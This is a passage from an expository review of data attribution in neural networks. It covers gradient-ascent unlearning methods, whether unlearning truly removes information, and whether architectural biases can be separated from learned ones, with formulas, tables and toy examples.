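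Further steps add something new because each one uses the gradient at the changed weights. Let $g_z$ and $g_q$ be the two gradients at $\theta_0$, and $H_z$ and $H_q$ the second derivatives of the two losses. After two steps, the test loss has changed by approximately

$$2\eta\,g_q^\top g_z+\eta^2\left(g_q^\top H_zg_z+2\,g_z^\top H_qg_z\right)$$

The first term is twice the one-step estimate. The terms in brackets depend on the curvature of the two losses, which a linear estimate leaves out.

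Taking more steps can also overshoot. In the earlier example of fitting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best estimate is 4, and removing the 10 should change it to 2. Gradient ascent on the 10 with a step size of ¼ first gives 2.5, which is the influence function's answer, and then 0.625. The estimate keeps falling with further steps because the loss on 10 has no maximum. Including the loss on all four numbers solves the problem here, since that total minus the loss on 10 has its minimum at exactly 2. Many unlearning methods include a similar term to preserve what the model learned from other data.

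### Unlearning whole datasets

In *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, Isonuma and Titov used gradient ascent to estimate the influence of entire datasets. Their method, UnTrac, unlearns one training dataset and measures how much the test loss rises. Because this takes a separate run for every dataset, they also tried UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test examples once and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. The two methods agree for a single small step on all the data, because the product of two gradients is the same in either order. With more steps their estimates diverge, and UnTrac-Inv worked best with large batches and few steps.

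Unlearning a task might only stop the model from answering in that task's format. To check this, Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned T5-XL, a model with 3 billion weights, on four small datasets. Two involved the same skill as the test, such as naming the next number, and two involved an unrelated skill. In each pair, one dataset used the same answer format as the test (digits instead of words) and the other did not. UnTrac gave higher scores to the two datasets with the same skill as the test, which agreed with retraining.

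The larger experiment used OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, pretrained for 40,000 steps on eight collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and news. Isonuma and Titov retrained it for the same number of steps, leaving out one collection at a time. They measured the loss on toxic statements (ToxiGen), sentences with gender stereotypes about occupations (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the retraining results, which measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line.

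| Collections | Test | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | TracIn | Influence function (Arnoldi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes | ToxiGen | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| | WinoBias | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Different sizes | ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| | WinoBias | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.36 |

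Only the two unlearning methods had a positive correlation in every row, but most of their correlations were modest. Eight collections are also very few for estimating a correlation. Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using ToxiGen, so the ToxiGen results are not an independent test.

UnTrac's results depended heavily on the optimiser. On ToxiGen, its correlation was 0.42 with Adam, which scales the update for each weight, and −0.15 with plain gradient ascent. The derivation above assumes plain gradient ascent, so it cannot explain why UnTrac works. The comparison may be unfair, though, because Isonuma and Titov used the same learning rate for every optimiser, so plain gradient ascent may have barely moved the weights.

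Even WinoBias, the test that came closest to measuring a preference, measured only the loss on stereotyped sentences. Training on a collection could lower that loss by teaching the model the names of occupations. Studying a preference would require comparing the loss on each sentence with the loss on its anti-stereotyped counterpart.

### Unlearning the model's own output

Image generators pose the same problem on a larger scale, since anyone asking which training images influenced a picture has to consider every image in the training set. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, unlearn the generated picture and rank the training images by how much their loss rises. Maximising the loss on the picture alone would also damage unrelated abilities, so they look for weights that minimise

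$$-L(\hat z,\theta)+\frac N2(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\hat z$ is the generated picture with its caption, $N$ is the number of training images, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which makes it costly to change weights that matter for the training data. They use only the diagonal of $F$ and update only some of the weights that connect the caption to the image. A few steps are enough, and sometimes one is.

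Wang and colleagues use an unusually direct retraining test. For each generated picture, they remove the highest-ranked images from a training set of about 100,000 and train a new model from scratch. They then check whether the new model has a higher loss on the picture and whether it still produces the picture from the same caption and random noise. The second check works because image generators trained separately on the same data tend to produce similar pictures from the same noise. Wang and colleagues report that their method found influential images more effectively than earlier methods.

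*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) adapted this approach to text. Its method, DABGO, copies a language model twice, then updates one copy with ten steps of gradient ascent on a generated passage and the other with ten steps of gradient descent on the same passage. The score of a training passage $x$ is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

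Using both directions has a mathematical advantage that may explain some of the method's success. If the copies move by exactly opposite amounts, $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, then

$$L(x,\theta_0+\delta)-L(x,\theta_0-\delta)=2\,\nabla L(x,\theta_0)^\top\delta+\text{third-order terms}$$

The second-order terms cancel. In practice the two paths are not exact opposites, and Berdoz and colleagues suggest that ascent and descent capture complementary information. Taking the absolute value also removes information about whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

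The tests of DABGO used small GPT-2-style models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books. The main measure was how much one more training step on the chosen passages changed the probability of the generated text. With ten passages from Wikipedia, the change averaged 78% for DABGO, 57% for an ordinary keyword search and 9% for random passages. With a single passage, keyword search did better, at 159% against 134% for DABGO. On the books, where the influence was more on style than on facts, the change with ten passages was 355% for DABGO and 103% for keyword search.

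This measure describes how training on a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from the passage's effect during the original training. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the model trained on books without the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss more than removing the other methods' choices, but the test covered only four generated texts.

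Both methods could in principle trace a preference back to training data. Researchers would change the weights to reduce the difference in log-probability between the main-auxiliary and first-auxiliary answers, rather than to unlearn one output, and then see which training sentences the model predicts less well. Predicting those sentences would rely on some of the same weights as the preference, but only retraining could show that the sentences had produced it.

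### Unlearning regions of a pretraining corpus

*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) used unlearning to study pretraining data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) combined unlearning with attribution in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They studied OLMo3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They compared four sets of multiple-choice questions: SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations; ARC-Challenge, which tests scientific reasoning; and two groups of subjects from MMLU, which tests knowledge.

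They found the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they sorted about 5.7 million documents into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and averaged the scores in each. The pattern for SocialIQA had little in common with the other three (correlations of at most 0.22), which resembled one another (0.76 to 0.86). Customer-support text about literature scored highest for SocialIQA but had negative scores for the other three.

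That odd label on the map may not identify what made the category's documents useful. They were short, with a lot of dialogue and words such as "I" and "you", and any of those properties might have helped. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, although the largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. An average score therefore indicates how useful a typical document is, not how much of the model's ability came from the whole category.

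To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues unlearned the highest-scoring documents within each topic and, separately, random documents from the same topic. They did this by training a small set of additional weights and merging them into the model. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the high-scoring documents than when it unlearned the random ones, across 24 topics and three random seeds.

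| Questions | Median extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The random control is the best feature of the experiment, because without it a fall in accuracy might only show that unlearning any text about literature harms the model. The comparison supports the attribution scores for social reasoning, although the effect is small. For scientific reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that unlearning also had selective effects in two other models, but that the influential categories differed with the training corpus.

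The experiment measured accuracy, so it tested what the model can do. A model can lose accuracy on social questions without changing which of two adequate rules it prefers. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 GPU-hours for the whole project, including sorting the corpus, computing attribution scores and unlearning.

### Suppressed, damaged or still there

A model may stop producing information that its weights still contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested this with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of these facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and questioned it about the rest. The retraining could not teach the remaining facts, so any the model recovered must still have been in its weights.

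They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the remaining facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the remaining facts}}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, one of which combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on other text. This somewhat overstates how much information survived, because guessing on multiple-choice questions keeps the rate above zero even when nothing is left. Still, most of the information remained. Facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning seemed easier to remove, so testing unlearning on a preference added by fine-tuning could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

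Deeb and Roger's result makes learned biases harder to measure. Researchers usually reveal a preference by fine-tuning the model on an ambiguous training set, but fine-tuning is what brought the facts back. If unlearning has only suppressed a feature for the main clause's verb, fine-tuning on ambiguous questions might restore it, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the unlearned sentences had nothing to do with the preference. If they skipped the fine-tuning and compared the probabilities of the two answers, they might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model had lost the preference when unlearning had only suppressed the output. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't transfer easily to grammar, because sentences that follow the same rule are not independent, and retraining on some of them could teach the rule again.

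Unlearning can also remove too much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues in which unlearning left gaps in related knowledge. A model that has unlearned centre-embedded sentences might become worse at all relative clauses, and then favour the first-auxiliary rule because it can no longer identify the main clause.

### A dispute about the word

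Such gaps have led some researchers to object to how others use the word "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve it for methods that aim to match retraining. Let $D$ be the training set, $F$ the data to forget, and $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ the model that results from training on everything else. Because training is random, this is a distribution over models. An unlearned model $\Theta'$ qualifies if

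$$\text{Dist}\left(\Theta',\Theta_{D\setminus F}\right)\le\tau$$

for some stated measure of distance between the two distributions and some tolerance $\tau$. For methods that only make certain outputs less likely, they prefer other names, such as suppression, and they put gradient ascent in that group.

One of their arguments applies to learned biases. Suppose a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to remove them. The model may refuse to repeat the solutions but keep the general skill it gained from them. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that skill, their influence is still present. A learned bias is similar to such a skill because it shows up in sentences unlike the ones that produced it. Low accuracy on the forgotten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the bias is gone.

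Yoon, Jun and No also point out that a worse score on the forgotten data doesn't always mean better unlearning, because a model that never saw the data would still get some of it right. A model that scores far below that level is no longer a guide to what effect the data had, so it can't be used for attribution.

Few methods for large models come close to meeting the definition. A method that falls short could still be useful for tracing a bias, as long as its estimates rank the possible sources in the same order as retraining would. The correlations in the UnTrac table don't test this directly because they compare values rather than rankings, but Isonuma and Titov report the same tendency for rankings.

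### The path problem

A further difficulty is that unlearning normally starts from the end of training, when early examples have already affected what the model learned from later ones. Better suppression or fewer side effects would not solve this.

The four numbers illustrate the simplest version. Suppose again that the estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in turn. The next table compares the lasting effect of the 10 with the effect of one step of gradient ascent on it, also with a step size of ½.

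| Order of training | Final estimate | True fall without the 10 | Fall after one unlearning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 2.75 | 0.63 | 3.63 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6.06 | 3.94 | 1.97 |

Unlearning makes the 10 seem more important when it came first, although it had far less lasting effect in that run. Gradient ascent changes the final estimate more when that estimate fits the 10 badly, and the later numbers had already pulled the estimate away from the 10.

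For a network, let $T_A$ stand for training on some early data $A$, and $T_B$ for training on everything after it. The trained model is $T_B(T_A(\theta_0))$, where $\theta_0$ now means the initial weights, and the model that never saw $A$ is $T_B(\theta_0)$. The difference between them is approximately

$$J_B\left(T_A(\theta_0)-\theta_0\right)$$

where $J_B$ describes how a small change in the weights before the later training affects the weights after it. This is the product of factors that unrolling follows through the training steps. Gradient ascent on $A$ at the end of training uses neither $J_B$ nor the change that $A$ originally made.

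Adding a term for the remaining data solved the problem of the mean because that problem has only one best answer. The term doesn't help when the remaining data is ambiguous. Suppose centre-embedded sentences led a network to the main-auxiliary rule early on, and both rules fit the rest of the text equally well. After the network unlearns the centre-embedded sentences, it still fits the rest with the main-auxiliary rule, so the loss doesn't push it towards the other rule. The bias would survive even though the network would never have acquired it without those sentences.

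How serious this is depends on how path-dependent training is. If training tends to reach the same rule by any route, starting from the finished model does little harm. In the experiment on arithmetic, a model trained first on code learned faster than one trained first on web text, which suggests that the route can matter. Unlearning the code afterwards would not remove the arithmetic that the code had helped the model learn.

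### A sounder experiment

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* recommends using unlearning only to screen candidates, and testing them by retraining or by continuing training from several checkpoints. A reasonable experiment on a learned bias would have four parts.

1. Unlearn the suspected sentences at several checkpoints, then resume training from each with sentences of that kind left out. If the bias forms early, an early removal should prevent it, while a late one may have no effect. Without the resumed training, the experiment would only show how sensitive each checkpoint is.
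2. Fine-tune every resulting model on the same ambiguous training set and test which rule it follows. A separate exercise that only one rule fits, like the ones Warstadt and colleagues used, would show whether the model can still follow the main-auxiliary rule at all.
3. Do the same with random text that matches the suspected sentences in amount and source, and unlearn it until the general loss has risen by the same amount. This separates the effect of the sentences from the damage that any unlearning does.
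4. Train a small model from scratch without the suspected sentences, and compare it with a small model that has unlearned them. The retrained model also shows when to stop, because its loss on the missing sentences is the level that unlearning should reach.

The comparison in the fourth part can reveal which way unlearning fails:

| After unlearning | After retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
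| Preference changes | Preference changes | The sentences contributed to it |
| Preference changes | No change | Unlearning damaged something else |
| No change | Preference changes | The bias was only suppressed, or later training had made it permanent |
| No change | No change | Other data produced the bias or could replace the missing sentences |

None of the unlearning studies above has all four parts. Matlin and colleagues' work on OLMo3 comes closest. It included matched random documents, but it used only one checkpoint and had no ambiguous training set.

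The networks of Qin and colleagues would be a good place to begin, because they are small and the result of retraining is already known. None of them learned the main-auxiliary rule when trained without centre-embedded statements. Researchers could take the networks that did learn the rule, make them unlearn those statements at different points in training, and see how late unlearning still removes the rule. If unlearning failed on these networks, it would be hard to trust on a model too large to retrain.

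## Can the architecture's biases be separated from the learned ones?

Researchers who trace a bias to data usually keep the architecture fixed. Qin and colleagues, for example, changed only the statements that their transformers copied, so their result shows how those statements affected that kind of network. Another architecture might have learned the same rule without them, or might have learned the other rule from them.

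Researchers can look for the architecture's contribution to a bias by studying networks that have seen little or no data, or by training several architectures on the same data and comparing them. Both methods have produced clear results, but neither gives a general way to separate that contribution from what the network learned.

### Networks with random weights

The same architecture can compute a huge range of functions, depending on its weights. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann et al., 2024) drew weights at random and examined the functions that resulted. The networks were untrained, so neither data nor gradient descent could have influenced the result.

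Many of the networks had two inputs and one output. The researchers evaluated each one on a regular grid of points, which gives a picture in shades of grey, and measured how complex the picture was. One of their measures breaks it into waves and takes the average frequency:

$$C=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. A picture with a strength of 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. If the two waves were equally strong, it would be 5.5. Teney and colleagues also used polynomials in place of waves, and measured how well a standard compression algorithm could shorten the list of outputs. The measures agreed closely.

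The results depended heavily on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input before passing on the result. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Nearly all the simple ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights.

| Part of the design | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Lower |
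| Layer normalisation (rescaling the activations in each layer) | Lower |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Lower |
| More units per layer | None |
| More layers or larger weights | Higher, but not in simple ReLU networks |
| Multiplying activations together, as attention does | Higher |

Teney and colleagues also built a network that favoured no frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice. The bias towards simple functions is therefore a property of certain popular designs, not of neural networks in general.

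Transformers combine parts from both ends of the table. The researchers gave GPT-2 new random weights 1,000 times and generated 100 tokens each time. The sequences were fairly easy to compress. Changing the activation function affected their complexity much as it had in the small networks.

To connect these measurements to trained networks, the researchers used an ambiguous training set. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and the number the network had to predict rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour. The researchers varied a constant that multiplied the input to each activation function. Designs that computed simple functions before training relied on the colour. Designs of medium complexity relied more on the digit, which is harder to recognise, but accuracy on digits fell again at higher complexity.

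All these networks were trained on the same data, so the difference came from their design. Teney and colleagues say the constant has no side effects on optimisation, but it also multiplies the gradients of the weights inside the activation function. Some of the effect could therefore have come from gradient descent.

They also checked whether the initial weights caused the preference for simple solutions. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and began training from weights that computed a complex one. Training did not produce a complex solution, which is evidence that the preference came from the architecture.

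Random networks reveal little about more specific preferences. A network with random weights doesn't form English questions, so researchers can't test which auxiliary verb it would move. Complexity is also an incomplete description of a bias. In a modular arithmetic task, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly on the harder versions but failed on new inputs. Networks with some other activation functions solved every version once the researchers had tuned a constant, but others failed however the researchers tuned it.

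### Random search instead of gradient descent

A second method uses a little data but no gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly.

They did this to test what they call the volume hypothesis. Among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well may simply take up far more room than those that generalise badly. For an ambiguous training set, the idea gives a precise meaning to architectural bias. If every network that computes either the main-auxiliary rule $M$ or the first-auxiliary rule $F$ fits the data, then random search finds them with odds of

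$$\frac{P(M\mid D)}{P(F\mid D)}=\frac{V_M}{V_F}$$

where $V_M$ and $V_F$ are the volumes of weights that compute each rule. These volumes are the prior in Bayes' rule, and they depend on the architecture and on the range from which one draws the weights.

The idea had earlier support. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes training an image classifier with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. With every method, the classifier generalised far better than a linear model. Chiang and colleagues went further by not searching for better weights at all. Using LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, they reported test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on small batches.

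Random search works only for tiny training sets, because the chance of guessing every label correctly shrinks quickly. With two classes, it is one in 65,536 for 16 images and about one in 4.3 billion for 32. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues give 32 training images as the maximum for random search. They used other gradient-free methods for larger sets, and acknowledge that those experiments do not test the volume hypothesis directly.

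According to the slides, SGD and random search performed similarly only when the researchers compared networks with similar training losses. Without that restriction, SGD would have done much better, because random search mostly found networks with higher losses.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) argues that even the restricted comparison put SGD at a disadvantage. Starting with weights between −1 and 1 makes a network's outputs very large, so its loss and gradients become tiny as soon as it classifies the training images correctly, and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and found another 2,000 by random search.

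| Range of the random weights | Accuracy with random search | Accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Standard range, scaled to each layer's size | Similar | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect random search, because multiplying a layer's weights in this network by a positive number multiplies all its outputs equally and leaves the classification unchanged. But it has a large effect on SGD, which adds less than one percentage point with one range of initial weights and more than 13 with the other.

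Peleg and Hein then varied the network's width and depth. Adding units to each layer helped SGD but left random search mostly unaffected, so they attribute this benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers made both methods worse to a similar degree, so they attribute the damage to the architecture. They do not claim that depth always hurts, and their experiments used only two classes and very few images.

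### What the theory adds

Mathematical results also disagree about how much work gradient descent does. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a network that multiplies several matrices together to reconstruct a hidden matrix $W^*$. The training data consists of measurements

$$y_i=\langle A_i,W^*\rangle$$

each of which is a weighted sum of the hidden matrix's entries, with the weights given by $A_i$. There are too few measurements to determine $W^*$, so many matrices fit. The hidden one has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. Alexander and colleagues scored the network only on new measurements about which the training data gives no information, so a good score depends entirely on the learner's preference for the right kind of matrix.

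They proved that widening the network makes random search worse, until it is no better than drawing a single set of weights and ignoring the data. The proof covers activation functions such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. They also proved that, without an activation function and with suitably rescaled weights, adding layers improves random search until it generalises perfectly. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. So the useful preference comes from the optimiser in wide networks of this type, while the architecture can supply it in deep ones.

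Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a more favourable result for random search in ReLU networks. They consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with its weights drawn uniformly from all those within a fixed range that fit $n$ training examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, could also explain the data. The chance that the large network gives a wrong answer on a new input is then at most of the order of

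$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. A large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 has roughly 9 million weights. If a network of width 10 and depth 3 is enough to explain the data, the top of the fraction is only 300,000.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. Most of the large network's weights can then vary without changing its outputs much, so these solutions take up an enormous volume of weight space. Madhow and Wang extend the result to data with some wrong labels, although the error grows with the number of wrong labels.

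This is compatible with the failure that Alexander and colleagues proved for wide networks. Their proof doesn't cover ReLU, and Madhow and Wang's limit also rises with $W$, so it guarantees nothing about a very wide network trained on a fixed number of examples.

Neither theory covers language, and neither predicts which of two equally small explanations a network would learn. The theories and the experiments together make it hard to defend a general claim that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture or mainly from the optimiser.

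### Comparing designs on the same questions

The question-formation exercise does test a choice between two particular rules. McCoy and colleagues used it in 2020 to compare recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state. Most language models are now transformers, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. However, few later studies have trained as many networks per design.

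They compared three kinds of recurrent unit (simple, GRU and LSTM). They also varied attention, which gives the network access to the whole input while it writes. Location-based attention selects positions in the input without using the words there, whereas content-based attention takes those words into account. The table shows how often the held-out questions began with the main auxiliary, as a median over 100 seeds.

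| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the training exercise | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the simple recurrent network's score by 0.21 and lowered the GRU's score by 0.61. The effect of attention type therefore depended on the recurrent unit.

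Part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs came from a limit on the GRU's internal state, which keeps its numbers between −1 and 1. Part of an LSTM's state can grow without limit. When McCoy and colleagues added such a limit to the LSTM with location-based attention, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. An unlimited state makes it easier to count words, which may favour a rule about word order.

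None of these recurrent networks had a general preference for grammatical structure. On a second exercise, changing verbs from past to present tense, every one that had learned the training exercise made the verb agree with the nearest noun. McCoy and colleagues therefore tried networks that combine words in the order of a tree, so that the parts of a clause come together before the clause joins the rest of the sentence. They varied the tree structure and the grammatical information separately:

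| Network | Correct grammatical analysis supplied? | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU reading in order | No | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU reading in order | Yes, as brackets in the text | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-shaped GRU | No, the same branching for every sentence | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree-shaped GRU | Yes, as the shape of the tree | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Only the tree-shaped network with the correct analysis preferred the grammatical rule in both exercises. When the training data clearly supported the first-auxiliary rule, the network followed that rule perfectly, so its design had given it a preference for the grammatical rule without preventing it from learning the other.

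It is debatable whether this preference is purely architectural, because someone had to supply the correct tree for each sentence, and that tree is information about the sentence. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) avoided this problem by adding a stack, a form of memory suited to nested structures, to several architectures. Transformers with one version of the stack generalised best on the question exercise without being given any trees.

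Data can produce the same preference in an ordinary GRU. McCoy and colleagues trained one on both exercises at once, with question data that clearly supported the main-auxiliary rule. Once the sentences in the two exercises had similar verbs, the GRU's score on the ambiguous tense exercise rose from 0.04 to 0.99. They suspect it learned agreement from sentences that happened to be in the question data, instead of transferring the rule for questions. Either way, a GRU reading words in order did as well on that exercise as the tree-shaped network, so we can't tell from the final score alone whether the design or the data was responsible.

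### Depth, width and the choice of text

Mueller and Linzen made a similar comparison for pretrained transformers. They fine-tuned T5 models of different sizes, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text. Larger models tended to do better on held-out questions. Accuracy rose about five times as steeply when the extra weights came from additional layers as when they came from longer word representations, and nearly three times as steeply as when they came from wider feed-forward layers.

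They suggest that each layer could represent larger parts of a sentence than the layer before it, which would make a rule about clauses easier to learn. The explanation is plausible, but they did not examine the models' internals in this experiment.

They then kept the architecture fixed and changed the training text. A model trained on five million words of speech to children chose the main auxiliary in well over half of the held-out questions. Models trained on general web text or Simple English Wikipedia needed 100 million words to do so, and models trained on the standard English Wikipedia needed a billion. Adding the speech to 100 million words of web text didn't raise the score, which went from 0.67 to 0.60. Even with the same architecture, the effect of the speech depended on the rest of the training data.

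Training data also has large effects in image classification. Image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape, so they may label a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that changing the architecture or training objective altered this tendency only slightly. Cropping the training images less severely and adding blur, noise and colour changes had a much larger effect, producing networks that usually classified by shape.

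Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a similar conclusion about large language models. They studied how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another, and found that the pretraining data determined this relationship. Changing the model size, the optimiser's settings or the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) generally had little effect, and so did replacing a transformer like Llama with Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

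This is good evidence about average performance, but two models can have the same loss on a dataset and still follow different rules where the training data is ambiguous. Llama and Mamba also both came out of a long search for architectures that work well on language, so their similarity is weak evidence about the many designs that researchers tried and abandoned.

Bencomo and colleagues found that the performance gap between architectures also depends on their initial weights. When they used meta-learning to find good initial weights for four common architectures, the gap shrank greatly or disappeared. All four still generalised poorly to problems far from those used in meta-learning.

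### Why a share may not exist

We can say what percentage of a bias comes from the architecture only if changing the architecture has the same effect on that bias whatever the training data is.

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reports a case where the architecture's effect can't be separated from the data's, because in-context learning depended on both. It appeared when the training data was bursty, meaning that examples of a class came in clusters, and when there were many rare classes. Natural language has both properties, since a name may occur ten times on one page and then not again for years. This kind of data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks.

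Some invented scores make the difficulty clear. Suppose that researchers measure in-context learning on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Plain data | Bursty data |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Architecture B | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Going from architecture A on plain data to architecture B on bursty data raises the score from 0.10 to 0.90. There are two correct ways to divide this gain of 0.80 between architecture and data, depending on which we change first. If we change the architecture first, the score stays at 0.10, so we attribute the whole gain to the data. If we change the data first, the score rises by 0.05, and we attribute the remaining 0.75 to the architecture.

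Averaging the two orders gives the architecture 0.375 and the data 0.425. Game theorists use this method, the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit fairly. The shares always add up to the total, but they depend on a decision to treat both orders equally, so no experiment could show that 0.375 is the architecture's true share.

The difference between the two effects is easier to interpret:

$$(0.90-0.15)-(0.10-0.10)=0.75$$

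Statisticians call this the interaction. If the architecture mattered equally for both kinds of data, the interaction would be zero and the order would make no difference. Here the interaction is nearly as large as the whole improvement.

McCoy and colleagues' tree experiment comes close to this invented case. On the tense exercise, almost the entire preference depends on having both the tree-shaped network and the grammatical analysis. Changing to the tree-shaped network first adds 0.03 to the score, because the tree is the wrong one. Supplying the grammatical analysis first lowers the score by 0.04, and the tree-shaped network then adds 0.94.

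Mueller and Linzen got less extreme results. They pretrained models with different numbers of layers on either ten million words of Wikipedia or five million words of speech to children. The table gives the share of held-out questions that began with the main auxiliary.

| Layers in each half of the model | Wikipedia | Speech to children |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
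| 16 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Moving from a two-layer model trained on Wikipedia to an eight-layer model trained on speech to children raises the score by 0.65. Adding the layers contributes 0.38 of this gain (58%) if we do it before changing the text, and 0.24 (37%) if we do it after. Both depth and training text matter, but depth matters less when the text is already helpful.

Part of the difference between two cells could also come from chance, because Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once. They chose the pretraining length that worked best for speech to children and used the same length for Wikipedia, which may have put Wikipedia at a disadvantage.

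### Attribution cannot separate the sources either

Data attribution does not isolate the data's effect from the architecture's. Most attribution formulas use gradients, and some also use the Hessian, both of which depend on the architecture because researchers calculate them from the network's computation. Datamodels don't need gradients, because researchers fit them to the results of retraining on subsets of the data. But the retrained networks all have the same architecture, so it affects those scores too.

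The learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick" provides a small example. Let $u$ be 1 for triangles and 0 for other shapes, and let $v$ be 1 for blue things and 0 for other colours. A network decides how blick-like an object is by computing

$$o=s\,a\,u+c\,b\,v$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights that start at 0, and $s$ and $c$ are constants that belong to the design. Train it for one step of size $\eta$ to give 1 for the blue triangle, using half the squared error as the loss. The weights become $a=\eta s$ and $b=\eta c$. The network's outputs for two new objects are then:

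| Design | Red triangle ($\eta s^2$) | Blue square ($\eta c^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $s=3$, $c=1$ | $9\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| $s=1$, $c=3$ | $\eta$ | $9\eta$ |

The network with the first design generalises mainly by shape, and the network with the second mainly by colour. If the right answer for each new object is 1, TracIn gives the blue triangle exactly the scores in the table. These scores correctly describe the example's effect on each network. But someone who had only the first network might conclude that the blue triangle teaches a rule about shape, when it teaches the other network a rule about colour.

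The example also shows why a learned bias is hard to recognise from later training. Suppose $s$ and $c$ were weights that pretraining had set to 3 and 1, and the researchers froze them during fine-tuning. The outputs and attribution scores for the blue triangle would be the same. To find out that the preference for shape was learned, researchers would have to extend the attribution to pretraining or change the pretraining data.

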